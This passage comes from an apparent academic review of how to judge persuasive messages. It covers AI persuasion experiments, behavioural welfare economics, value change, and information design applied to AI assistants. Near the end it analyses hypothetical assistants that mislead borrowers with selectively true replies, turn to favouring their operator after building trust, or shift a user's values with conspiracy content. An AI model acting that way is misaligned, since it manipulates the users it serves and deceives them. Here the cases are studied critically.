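| Policy opinions, human persuaders, 2026 | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, not detectable |
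| Donations, lead of AI over canvassers | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence after about 4.5 months, not detectable |
| Moral ratings, arguments for strictness (26 people) | +1.3 points out of 9 | +1.5 after two weeks |
| Moral ratings, arguments for leniency (47 people) | −0.5 points out of 9 | −0.7 after two weeks |
| Value priorities | 0.31–0.43 points | Close to zero by the next task |

The policy and donation figures for 2026 come from a follow-up survey that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in September with 2,782 people from the opinion experiments. They had not preregistered the survey.

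If a persuasive effect fades, that does not show which kind of change the message caused. A Bayesian who remembered everything would have no reason to expect her opinion to return to its earlier position, but real people forget facts and hear opposing arguments. A shift of attention would also fade once people started thinking about something else. Durable effects are just as ambiguous, because a person can remember a false claim for years. Rahman and colleagues mention that a 30-minute exercise aimed at particular values had effects still detectable four weeks later, so a short-lived change after one undirected conversation does not mean that reported values always return to their earlier levels.

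### Outcomes these experiments did not measure

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns opinions about policies. None of the experiments described here measured people's goals, such as which career they want or how much of their lives they want to give to a cause. None tracked general values over months of repeated conversations, although Hackenburg and colleagues suggest repetition as a subject for future work. The participants were adults or university students, so the results may not apply to younger people who have not yet settled what they care about.

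The AI experiments also did not measure factual beliefs and preferences before and after the same message, so their results cannot separate changes in beliefs from changes in preferences.

Researchers could extend the donation experiment to test whether the conversation about Save the Children changed people's beliefs or their preferences. After the conversation, they could offer participants a choice of several children's charities, with independent figures on what each one achieves. If people had only learned that Save the Children was effective, they should give more to that charity and not to the others. If they had come to care more about children, they should give more to the others too. The researchers could then correct any false claims and let participants change their donations. Those who had given because of the claims should take their money back, while those who now cared more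 about children would have a reason to leave it.

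## Judging messages by choices made under different frames

Suppose a donor gives to the parish fund after reading one letter but to a national charity after reading another containing the same facts. Whether the second letter benefited her depends on which gift she prefers. Economists usually infer this by revealed preference, which ranks what a person chooses above what she could have chosen instead, but here that method would rank each gift above the other.

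Using one letter as the benchmark would assume that its frame is the right one. The judge who heard the prosecutor's speech was worse off by her original utilities but not by the framed ones, and the borrower's welfare depended on whether one used the objective or the subjective criterion. Economists have proposed several standards that do not simply favour one frame. Most compare what a person, or people like her, would choose under different presentations, so they suit temporary effects better than lasting changes of value.

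### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. They separate the menu of options from the ancillary condition, any feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that an outsider should ignore when evaluating the options. A frame is an ancillary condition, but new evidence is not, because Bernheim and Rangel define the menu partly by the information she has.

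To tell an ancillary condition, or frame, from a feature of the options, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the shopper's behalf. A red car is still red when someone else chooses it, so its colour is a feature of the option. By this test, an advertisement that makes shoes more enjoyable to wear is part of what the shopper buys, while a pitch that affects her only as she decides is a frame.

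If each frame gives her one ranking, which she applies to every menu, the rule places one option above another exactly when it is higher in every frame. The table shows what happens as a donor receives more letters:

| Letter | Her ranking after reading it | Comparisons that hold in every letter so far |
|---|---|---|
| Story about her neighbours | Fund, charity, keep the money | Fund over charity; fund over keeping; charity over keeping |
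| Story about a famine abroad | Charity, fund, keep the money | Fund over keeping; charity over keeping |
| Famine story and a reminder of her bills | Charity, keep the money, fund | Charity over keeping |
| Reminder of her bills alone | Keep the money, fund, charity | None |

A new letter can only remove comparisons, so a sender who invents enough frames could leave an observer with no ranking.

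The comparisons that survive never form a circle. If the fund beat the charity, the charity beat keeping the money and keeping the money beat the fund, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because a better option would always be available. But she has to choose one of them. This argument assumes that the observer knows what she would choose from every menu. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a from all three. The choices from pairs alone would produce a circle. The choice from all three removes it, because a was chosen when c was available, so the rule no longer ranks a and c.

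Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that makes finer comparisons must sometimes overrule a choice. But if a letter leads the donor to switch from the fund to the charity without changing the facts, she has chosen each gift when the other was available. Because the rule overrules neither choice, it cannot rank the gifts, so it cannot show whether the letter helped or harmed her unless the observer has grounds to ignore one of her choices.

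### Which frames to ignore

Suppose an interview shows that both reminders of her bills made the donor think a gift meant a monthly payment. If the observer excludes those two letters, both gifts again rank above keeping the money. The fund and the charity remain unranked against each other because she understood the other letters.

The observer does not yet know which option is worse, so cannot exclude a letter for having led her to it. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding a decision when there is evidence that the person misperceived what she was choosing between. They describe someone who picks x when he hears about the options and y when he has to read part of the information. If the room was too dark to read in, his choice of x is the better guide. The observer can establish that the room was too dark without knowing whether x is better than y.

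Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to Americans in Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These pedestrians know that traffic comes from the right, but they are not attending to it. Where the evidence is weaker, Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally treating a decision as suspect, then checking whether including it changes the conclusions.

They are more doubtful about other grounds for exclusion:

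- Asking the donor which letter she would rather decide by only adds another choice, which may also depend on its frame. If the two choices conflict, a further question would be needed to settle which one counts, and so on without end.
- Following whichever choice she makes most often requires a way of counting frames, and the sender can produce as many as he likes. A rare frame may also be the one that helps her to think clearly.
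- Keeping only choices that are consistent with each other does not settle how many to keep, since any single choice is consistent with itself.

Ferreira reviews two broader answers in *Which choices merit deference*. One is to defer only to choices that stay the same across contexts and over time, which gives no ranking of the donor's two gifts. The other is to defer only to choices that follow rational deliberation, which requires evidence about how the donor made each choice. A persuasive letter may have guided that deliberation, for instance by determining which reasons she thought of first.

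Misperception is the most defensible ground for excluding choices, but it does not cover messages that change utilities. If the prosecutor's speech raised the judge's prior, her mistake about the facts would justify excluding her verdicts, but they would still count if the speech lowered her threshold for convicting.

### Inferring one preference from a model of mistakes

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that Bernheim and Rangel's ranking gets coarser as evidence accumulates. They assume instead that a person has one underlying ranking, which irrelevant details distort. The observer starts with a model of the distortion, which specifies the rankings that someone with a given underlying ranking might display. He then looks for an underlying ranking that could have produced all the rankings she displayed.

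Suppose a voter ranks three parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and as Centre, Right, Left on another. Only Centre and Right appear in the same order both times. But if her errors can reverse only parties that are adjacent in her underlying ranking, that ranking must be Centre, Left, Right. She swapped the first two parties the first time and the last two the second time.

Under this approach, an observer can conclude that a sales pitch was harmful. In an example adapted from theirs, a shop shows a customer phones a, b and c in that order. She normally buys c if it is available and otherwise a. After the salesman urges her not to be too fussy, she buys a if it is available and otherwise c. An observer might suppose that she takes the first phone that is good enough and, if none is, goes back to the best. Before the pitch, she passed over a to reach c, so a was not good enough and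 c must be better. After it, she stopped at a without considering c, so the pitch led her to buy a even when c, which she prefers, was available.

The verdict depends on the model. If the observer assumes that the customer makes small errors like the voter's, either a or c could be her favourite. Her choices can rule out some models, though more than one may remain. For example, a shopper who could not go back to an earlier phone, and who settled for the last one when none was good enough, would normally have bought b from a menu of a and b, but this customer bought a.

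A model can even reverse a comparison on which all the choices agree. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. He puts b above a both times. But if anyone who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything between them, the only underlying rankings that fit are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. An observer would need strong independent evidence for that model before telling him that he prefers a to b.

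### Learning from people who resist the frame

Both approaches require observations of the same person under several frames, which researchers rarely have. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what researchers can learn when each person chooses only once.

Suppose 80 percent of people choose A when it is the default and 50 percent choose it when B is the default. Anyone who chooses A against the default would presumably also choose it if it were the default, and the same goes for B. The population therefore divides into three groups:

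| Share of people | Choice when A is the default | Choice when B is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | A |
| 30% | A | B |
| 20% | B | B |

Of the 70 percent who choose consistently, 50 ÷ 70, or about 71 percent, prefer A. The researchers do not need to know which individuals are consistent. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. The frame does not change anyone's preference between the options.
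2. Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose, as when researchers assign frames at random.
3. People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer it.
4. The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, so nobody chooses A only when B is the default.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both frames. For example, some people may never join a pension plan because they always put too much weight on the present. The first assumption excludes messages that change preferences. The method can therefore correct for a slogan that makes people choose carelessly, but not for a sermon that makes them care more about the poor.

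The choices do not reveal what the 30 percent who follow the default prefer. All of them might prefer A, or none, so the share of the whole population that prefers A could be from 50 to 80 percent. Without the fourth assumption, that share could be as low as 30 percent, even though at least half choose A under each default.

Goldin and Reck apply the method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation was 49.1 percent when employees had to opt in and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. By the same calculation, 63.2 percent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enrol. Estimates for everyone else depend on what one assumes about them:

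| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They resemble consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They resemble consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| People go against the default only when enough is at stake for them | 56% | 69% |

Researchers can also learn about this group by changing how strongly the frame affects people. In a hypothetical case, 40 percent of customers share their data when they must opt in and 65 percent when they must opt out. If a simpler form changes these figures to 45 and 50 percent, another 20 percent of customers have become consistent. The proportion who share their data under both defaults has risen by 5 points, so a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to share. Researchers could study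 a sales pitch in the same way by giving some customers a day to think it over, as long as the delay did not change their preferences.

### The inner rational agent

A deeper objection is that people who follow the frame may have no hidden preference to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, economists who remove the shell's effects have no good reason to expect coherent preferences underneath.

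The objection applies most directly to Rubinstein and Salant, who assume that an underlying ranking exists. Goldin and Reck also give every employee a definite preference, including those who follow the default, but their result for consistent choosers does not need that assumption. They note that someone who thinks the other employees have no relevant preferences can use only that result.

Ignoring people who follow the frame can change a decision. If support for a referendum is 80 percent under one wording and 50 percent under another, showing each wording to half the voters produces 65 percent support. That falls short of a two-thirds majority, although 71 percent of consistent voters are in favour.

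Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification does not require an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on how she reasons. This makes the idea less mysterious, but it may not settle the donor's case, because coherence rules out ranking each gift above the other without determining which ranking she should give up.

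The objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because the rule does not treat choices as evidence of hidden preferences. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to Sugden's criticisms of the field and argues that Sugden's own approach has limitations. In an earlier paper, Bernheim explains that he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, rather than wellbeing or underlying objectives. They exclude decisions because the person misunderstood the options, not because an inner self would have chosen differently. This answers the charge about hidden preferences but leaves many framed choices unranked.

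### Judging opportunities instead of choices

Sugden thinks economics may have to do without coherent preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes the failures of the conventional theory of choice as systemic, not as isolated anomalies or errors. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposes judging an economic system by the opportunities it gives people instead. Richard Godden's review of Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* quotes its principle that "more opportunity for that person is better than less." Under this principle, a larger set of options is better for the donor even if she would choose differently from it each day.

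The criterion can support markets even if consumers are inconsistent. In Sugden's model of an exchange economy, rational traders compete for profit by trading with non-rational consumers, and the equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

A letter that changes only the wording leaves the donor's options unchanged, so by this standard it neither helps nor harms her. The standard is more useful for judging the rules that govern persuasion. A right to cancel gives a buyer an extra option, so it is an improvement if prices and everything else stay the same, whether or not the pitch misled her.

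*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology. The paper draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to experience their actions as their own. Someone who accepts that theory could object to a manipulative message even if it left every option open.

### One sale and a whole policy

The example of the salesman who pitches the same fund as growth or as protection tests these standards. A customer who thinks a boom has probability 0.8 buys after the growth pitch but would refuse after the protection pitch.

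The verdict can change if we evaluate his whole policy instead of a single sale. By matching his pitch to the evidence he always makes a sale, although without evidence she would refuse under either pitch. The standards give these results:

| Standard | One sale, with a boom at 0.8 | The whole policy, compared with never buying |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | No verdict, because the pitches lead to different choices | Harmful, because she refuses under both pitches |
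| Rubinstein and Salant's approach | Depends on which pitch the model treats as a distortion | Harmful, if either pitch reveals her underlying preferences |
| Goldin and Reck's method | No verdict if all customers are like her, because nobody is consistent | Harmful, because everyone consistently refuses |
| Sugden's criterion | No objection, because she can refuse | No objection, because she can refuse |

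The first three standards can detect the harm because they include what she would choose before the salesman matches his pitch to the evidence.

This test works less well when a sender uses one frame throughout. For example, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would condemn the prosecutor's policy only if there were grounds to exclude his speech, and there are none when the judge understood all the facts.

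## Judging messages that change values for good

Unlike a frame that soon wears off, a sermon may change a listener's values for life. Suppose he starts giving a tenth of his income to the poor. The idea would have appalled him a year earlier, but ten years later he thinks it was the best decision he ever made. Whether the sermon helped him depends on whether we use his earlier or his later judgement.

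### Advertising judged by tastes before and after

Dixit and Norman (1978) faced this problem in *Advertising and Welfare*, which studies advertisements that change consumers' tastes. They evaluated markets first by consumers' tastes before the advertising, then by their tastes afterwards. Each time, they used the same tastes to judge the market with and without the advertising.

For example, suppose a monopolist has one customer and no production costs. When the customer is buying q units, the most she would pay for a little more is $10 − q per unit, so q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to her in total. The seller does best by charging $5, and she buys 5 units. An advertisement that costs him $8 raises the 10 in both formulas to 12. He now charges $6 and she buys 6 units, so she spends $36 instead of $25.

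| Tastes used | Worth of 5 units without the advertisement | Worth of 6 units with it | Customer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes throughout | $37.50 | $42 | −$6.50 | $3 | −$3.50 |
| Later tastes throughout | $47.50 | $54 | −$4.50 | $3 | −$1.50 |
| Earlier tastes without it, later tastes with it | $37.50 | $54 | $5.50 | $3 | $8.50 |

The first two rows follow Dixit and Norman's method, and the customer loses in both. Of the seller's extra $11 in revenue, $6 comes from selling a sixth unit and $5 from charging $1 more for each of the five units she would have bought anyway. That $5 is only a transfer from her to him, but he counts it when deciding whether to advertise. He therefore spends $8 to sell a unit that is worth $4.50 to her by her earlier tastes and $6.50 by her later ones.

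Dixit and Norman conclude that markets produce too much advertising of this kind, even when it is judged by the tastes consumers have after seeing it and the profits count as a benefit. They find the case stronger in oligopoly than in monopoly, and strongest in monopolistic competition. The argument depends on advertising raising prices, which it does not always do. In 1972 Lee Benham found that eyeglasses cost substantially more in American states that banned all eyeglass advertising than in states without restrictions.

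### The dispute over the third row

Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that consumers may really get more out of a product once it is advertised, for example because the product then brings them prestige. If so, the first five units became $10 more valuable to the customer, and the third row of the table is the right comparison.

Dixit and Norman (1979) replied in the same journal that utility under one set of tastes cannot be subtracted from utility under another, because the two have no common scale. Measuring in dollars does not solve this, because the customer would also pay more for the product if the advertisement only made her discontented with everything else she owns.

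Becker and Murphy treat advertisements as goods, which lets them compare old and new tastes within a single "metautility" function. They conclude that there may be too much advertising or too little. Their method requires a stable function that ranks having the new tastes against having the old ones, and a religious convert may have no such function.

Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap in the result for later tastes. Dixit and Norman had assumed that, before the advertising, the goods already went to the people who would value them most afterwards. Suppose a dealer has one vase, which Carol values at $60 and David at $50. After an advertisement, David values it at $90 and buys it instead of Carol. Judged by later tastes, the vase is worth $30 more to David than to Carol, and the dealer's revenue also rises by $30, so the dealer has no incentive to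 advertise too much. Judged by earlier tastes, selling to David instead of Carol wastes $10.

It now matters whether a message is judged by a person's earlier or later tastes. In a textbook chapter called *Advertising and Welfare*, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) use later tastes for informative advertising, such as news that broccoli is healthy, and earlier tastes for persuasive advertising. Their rule for informative advertising fits the Bayesian model, in which accurate news helps a person pursue what she already wanted. Their rule for persuasive advertising treats a person's earlier tastes as her true ones, which is plausible for a perfume advertisement but less so for a teacher who gets a pupil to love Bach.

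### A student who would be glad either way

A student has places to study both medicine and music and cannot decide between them. Her aunt, a surgeon, talks her into medicine. The student already knew the hours, the pay and her chances of success in each career, so the aunt changed only what her niece cared about. Fifteen years later the student is a doctor and is glad that they talked. But her cello teacher could have talked her into music instead, and she would have been glad of that too.

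If a message changes only a person's values, her earlier and later values are bound to conflict over it. Let a₀ be the best option by her earlier utility function u₀, and a₁ the best by her later one, u₁. If her beliefs and options stay the same, then:

u₀(a₁) ≤ u₀(a₀) and u₁(a₁) ≥ u₁(a₀)

A message that changes only a person's values can never improve her choice as judged by her earlier values, or worsen it as judged by her later ones. This leaves aside any pleasure or distress that the message itself causes. Dixit and Norman's customer could lose by both standards only because the price also rose.

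The main advantage of using the receiver's earlier values as a benchmark is that the sender cannot tamper with them, since they exist before he speaks. Judged by those values, free information also cannot be expected to hurt the receiver. The drawback is that all moral and aesthetic education becomes at best harmless. A boy of six who would rather watch cartoons than learn to read gains nothing, by his values at six, from a teacher who gives him a love of books. The student's earlier values cannot settle whether her aunt helped or harmed her, because she had not made up her mind. If she had leaned towards music, her aunt would have harmed her by those values, however happy she has been since.

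The case for judging the aunt's advice by the student's later values is that she will live with the result as a doctor, not as an undecided student. But by that standard, a cult's message would also count as good if it won a recruit's lasting devotion. The student's gladness is also weak evidence that the advice was good, because she would have been just as glad to be a musician. It shows that medicine turned out well by a doctor's values, but not whether music would have been better for her.

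The social theorist Jon Elster gave another reason to distrust later values in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because people adjust what they want to what they can get, without intending to or noticing. If later preferences were the standard, a government would count as improving its citizens' lives if it closed off their options and waited for them to stop minding. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, and with learning from experience. A preference based on what someone has learned about two ways of life should stay the same when a lost option returns, but an adaptive preference may reverse. If the student had lost interest in music only after failing an audition, a second offer from the conservatoire would be a good test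 of whether she had adapted.

One cautious response is to call a message harmful or helpful only when it is so by both the receiver's earlier values and their later ones. The two inequalities imply that this standard almost never applies to a pure change of values. It is more useful when the sender also raises the price or controls the evidence. For example, the customer who bought the fund under matched pitches was worse off by both sets of values.

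### Giving each self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a person who expects her values to change decides by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. She would then judge each career partly by the values she would come to hold in it. Pettigrew's theory is about how people should choose, but an observer could use the same average to judge the aunt's advice.

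Suppose the student's values can be put on one scale, and that her past selves get no weight:

| Whose values | Life as a doctor | Life as a musician |
|---|---|---|
| The undecided student | 6 | 6 |
| The same student, had she leaned towards music | 5 | 7 |
| The self she would become in that career | 9 | 8 |

If the undecided student gives her later self weight w, she should value medicine at 6 + 3w and music at 6 + 2w, so medicine has the higher value for any w above 0. If she had leaned towards music, the values would be 5 + 4w for medicine and 7 + w for music, and medicine's would be higher only if w was more than 2/3.

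The average allows for growth while still counting the preferences the person had before the message. But it needs the common scale that Dixit and Norman said was missing. If the doctor's 9 reflects only a more emphatic way of talking and should be a 7, music has the higher average for the undecided student at every positive weight. Pettigrew defends comparisons between a person's selves, but a sender could exploit them. If a preacher makes converts fanatical enough, their new preferences could outweigh any objection from their former selves, unless the weights or the scale limit how much a fanatic's enthusiasm counts.

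### What she would want if she knew more

Another approach is to ask what the student would want if she knew everything relevant. This would correct her mistakes without deferring to whoever spoke to her last. It works well for someone who would give up cigarettes if she understood the risks.

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this approach fails for some choices. A transformative experience, such as having a first child, teaches a person something she could not have learned in any other way and changes what she cares about. If medicine is like this, nobody can teach the student in advance what it is like to love surgery, because she can learn that only by coming to love it. An adviser who had lived both lives might know enough to compare them, but his preference could depend on which life he lived first.

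The student can still consult surveys of doctors and musicians, which might show how satisfied each group is. Paul's critics have stressed the value of such evidence. However, medicine has already changed the doctors who answer, so relying on their answers raises the same problem as relying on her later values. Paul suggests that people can choose an experience partly because they want to discover who they will become. That gives the student a reason to try either career, but an observer cannot use it to judge whether her aunt steered her well.

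Judging a message by second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want, requires less knowledge. A man who wishes he cared more about the poor has grounds to welcome a sermon that makes him care, even though the resulting donations are a loss by the first-order preferences he had before it. An observer who uses the second-order preferences people held before a message can therefore approve some kinds of growth and reject others. But many people, perhaps including the student, have no settled view about what they should want. A message can also change second-order preferences, and an observer who uses the later ones will readily approve of a cult that teaches its members to be proud of their devotion.

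### Judging how the message worked

All of these standards rate the outcome by some set of values. One could instead judge the influence itself. Crisp, in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, argues that persuasive advertising overrides consumers' autonomy because it manipulates them without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that it creates desires in a way that removes the possibility of deciding. By this kind of standard, it matters whether the aunt gave her niece considerations to weigh or made her feel guilty until she gave in.

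Under a process standard, we can approve of an education and condemn a cult even if both leave people glad of what happened to them. The standard also doesn't require a common scale for utilities. But it is hard to say what counts as a person's own reasoning. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments thought up their own arguments for political answers they had never given, so reasoning can be part of the manipulation. The aunt could do something similar by asking only what her niece would miss about medicine. A stricter test is whether the change would last if the niece found out exactly how her aunt had brought it about.

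Young children are a harder case, because parents have to shape their values before the children can reason about them. Adults, too, often come to love music by hearing it rather than by accepting an argument. A process standard that allowed only influence through reasons would rule out much of upbringing and a common way of coming to love music.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers a way to include some of this. An aspirant is someone working to acquire a value she does not yet fully have. Callard's example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she senses that there is something in classical music worth loving, though it still bores her. Her reasons are what Callard calls proleptic, meaning that they rest partly on what moves her now, such as chocolate she may promise herself for staying awake, and partly on a value she so far understands only vaguely. Neither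 her earlier nor her later values describe her position, since she is already trying to leave the earlier ones behind and does not yet have the later ones. Callard also doubts that such changes usually come from a single leap, as Paul's examples may suggest, because people can work towards them over years.

Callard's account would support the aunt's talk if the student had already been volunteering on a hospital ward to find out what her aunt saw in medicine, because the talk would have helped with the student's own project. It gives the aunt much less support if the student had never thought of coming to care about medicine. The account also doesn't settle which values are worth aspiring to. A young man who works hard at becoming a ruthless gangster differs from the music student only in that music is worth loving. To treat the two differently, an observer needs a view about what is valuable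 that doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

### Where the verdicts part

Small changes to the student's story show what each standard depends on. In all three versions below, she becomes a doctor and is later glad:

| Standard | Undecided; her aunt gives reasons | Leaned towards music; her aunt gives reasons | Undecided; her aunt wears her down with guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | No verdict | Harmed | No verdict |
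| Later values | Helped | Helped | Helped |
| Agreement of both | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Weighted average, on the numbers above | Helped | Helped only if her later self gets more than 2/3 of the weight | Helped |
| Fully informed preferences | No verdict, if Paul is right | No verdict, if Paul is right | No verdict, if Paul is right |
| Earlier second-order preferences | Depends on whether she wanted to care more about medicine | Depends on the same thing | Probably wronged, if she wanted not to be manipulated |
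| Process | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wronged |

Anyone who blames the aunt more in the second version than in the first must believe that the earlier self has some authority over what comes later. Those who see no difference can rely on later values or on process alone. In the third version, the student ends up with the same career and values as in the first, so the two cannot be distinguished by outcome alone. Judging them differently depends on another premise, that the origin of a value matters as well as its content.

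A person can be wronged without being worse off. The doctor whose aunt made her feel guilty may still have a better life than she would have had otherwise, and a process standard cannot settle whether she does. But the aunt could have applied that standard before she spoke, whereas the doctor's gladness came fifteen years later and was partly the aunt's doing.

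## Whether information design can describe AI assistants

A student choosing between medicine and music could now consult an AI assistant instead of her aunt. The company behind the assistant has already shaped how it will reply, much as the prosecutor designs his investigation before he knows the result, so information design might seem well suited to such conversations. To see how far it applies, we have to identify what in them corresponds to each part of the Bayesian persuasion model.

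### Who the sender is

The sender could be the developer that trains the language model, the operator that builds a service on it and writes its instructions, or the model itself, which produces the words. These parties may want different things. For example, a developer might want people to keep using the assistant, while a bank that operates it might want to sell loans.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes the actions an AI system has learned to take from the way designers and institutions structure the interaction, such as how the system presents options. Both affect the user, so the natural choice of sender is whoever sets the overall rule that turns situations into messages, usually the developer and the operator together. The model itself would be a sender only if it had its own aims for what users do.

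The limits on persuasion don't depend on who designed the signal or why, because Bayes plausibility holds for every signal. But predicting which signal users will face requires knowing whose aims shaped it.

### Whether training amounts to commitment

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a given text. Those probabilities stay the same until someone retrains the model or changes its instructions. This resembles the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. It may be firmer than a salesman's commitment, since he can abandon his policy whenever a sale depends on it. But the developer can replace the model, and the operator can rewrite the instructions, without telling users.

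A more basic difference is that a signal maps states to messages, while the model maps text to text. Suppose a borrower asks whether her loan has a fee for early repayment. If the bank has given the assistant her contract, the reply can depend on whether there is a fee. Without the contract or some other clue, the fee doesn't affect how likely the assistant is to give any particular reply, so even a confident answer contains no information about her loan.

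### Whether the user knows the signal

Users rarely know how often an assistant would have given the same reply if the facts had been different. They can learn from experience, though. Lin describes work with Yiling Chen on receivers who learn this way when the sender makes no commitment.

In Lin's example, a professor recommends candidates to a recruiter, and 20 percent of the candidates are suitable. The recruiter hires a recommended candidate if the chance that he is suitable is at least 0.5. With commitment, the professor can therefore place at most 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40 percent of candidates. Without it, he could write honest letters for a while and then recommend everyone. The table shows what happens, on invented numbers of candidates, if the recruiter judges the letters by their overall record:

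| | Candidates | Recommended and hired | Suitable among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the letters are honest | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| While he recommends everyone | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 160 | 80 |

By the end, only half of the hired candidates have been suitable, and the recruiter is about to stop trusting the letters. The professor has placed 40 percent of all the candidates, the same share as with commitment. Lin reports that in some cases a sender can beat that limit against receivers who use certain common learning rules. The sender cannot beat it if the receiver's learning has "no swap regret", which means that, in the long run, the receiver could not have gained much by replacing one of her actions with another every time she took it.

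An assistant that gave honest answers for a year and then began to favour its operator's products would have the same effect as the professor's letters. Users who relied on its overall record would be slow to notice the change.

### Three conversations

The remaining parts of the model are the state, the prior and the user's utility. How well they fit depends on what the user asks:

| The user's question | Assumption that fails | Available repair |
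|---|---|---|
| Does my loan have a fee for early repayment? | She knows the signal | Disclose the signal, or model what she believes about it |
| Which of my two aims matters more to me? | Belief sufficiency, if he has no settled answer | A set of utilities, or taste in the state if he has an answer |
| What should I live for? | Fixed utility | None that restores a limit on the sender |

For the borrower, the state is whether her own loan has a fee. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it has no fee, and she will sign only if that chance is at least 0.8. The bank's assistant replies "most customers repay early without a fee" to everyone whose loan has no fee and to half of those whose loan has one. It tells the others about their fee.

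Every reply is true. After the reassuring reply, a borrower who knew the rule would put the chance of no fee at 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 and refuse to sign. But if she assumes that only a tenth of borrowers with a fee get that reply, she puts the chance at 0.6 ÷ 0.64 = 0.94 and signs. Her average belief over both replies is then 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.75, above her prior of 0.6, so Bayes plausibility fails even though she values money exactly as before.

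This failure is fairly easy to repair. The bank could show her the clause in the contract. Auditors could also measure the assistant's rule by asking it the same question thousands of times, with and without a fee in the contract, and counting how often it gives each reply, which they could hardly do with a human salesman.

The second user is a man choosing between a well-paid job in another city and a job near his elderly mother. He knows the facts about both jobs and wants to work out whether the pay or being near her matters more to him. If he already has an answer but hasn't recognised it, the model can treat his taste as part of the state, as it can for the car buyer before her test drive. If he has no settled answer, a set of utility functions describes him better, as it did the undecided donor. The assistant's wording can then sway him only between options that the set leaves open.

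Researchers could look for the difference by varying the order of the assistant's questions. Suppose many men with the same doubts have this conversation, and half discuss their mothers first while the rest discuss pay first. If the questions only reveal a taste that already exists, and the men interpret their own answers correctly, both groups should end with the same average probability that their mothers matter more. Averages of 0.7 and 0.3 would mean that the questions did something other than reveal an existing taste, or that the men misinterpreted their answers.

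The third user is a sixteen-year-old girl. Facts such as what nurses do all day or how musicians earn a living can help her, and the persuasion model can describe how she learns them. But all those facts together may not settle what she should live for.

The two repairs for the man do not work for her, because the conversation may help create her taste, as holding the puppy could. It may also introduce an aim outside any set of utilities fixed in advance. A theorist could still describe what happens by assigning a utility function to each possible reply, as with the two pitches for the fund. But if the sender could lead her to any aim by choosing the right reply, without changing her beliefs, Bayes plausibility would not limit the sender at all.

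### Decision processes with changing rewards

To describe the girl's conversation, we need a model in which the assistant's actions can change how she evaluates things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose one. They begin with the Markov decision process, a standard model of a machine that acts repeatedly. At each step the machine takes an action, the situation changes with certain probabilities, and the machine collects a reward. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

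- S, the set of possible situations
- Θ, the set of the person's possible cognitive states
- A, the set of actions the machine can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the situation from s to s′ and the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person would assign to a step if she were in cognitive state θ

The machine can influence the person through T, because its actions can change her cognitive state, θ. A policy influences her if it makes a given sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be if the machine did nothing. Each θ has its own reward function, so she can object now to something she would later enjoy.

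The five parts do not specify which evaluation should count when a person's evaluations differ between cognitive states. The designer has to add an objective that scores each whole sequence of situations, cognitive states and actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he gives 10 to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracies. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 and 100. If he starts in his natural state, the totals over three steps are:

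| Whose evaluation counts | System does nothing | System always shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's, throughout | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob's, throughout | −300 | 300 |
| Bob's at the time of each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

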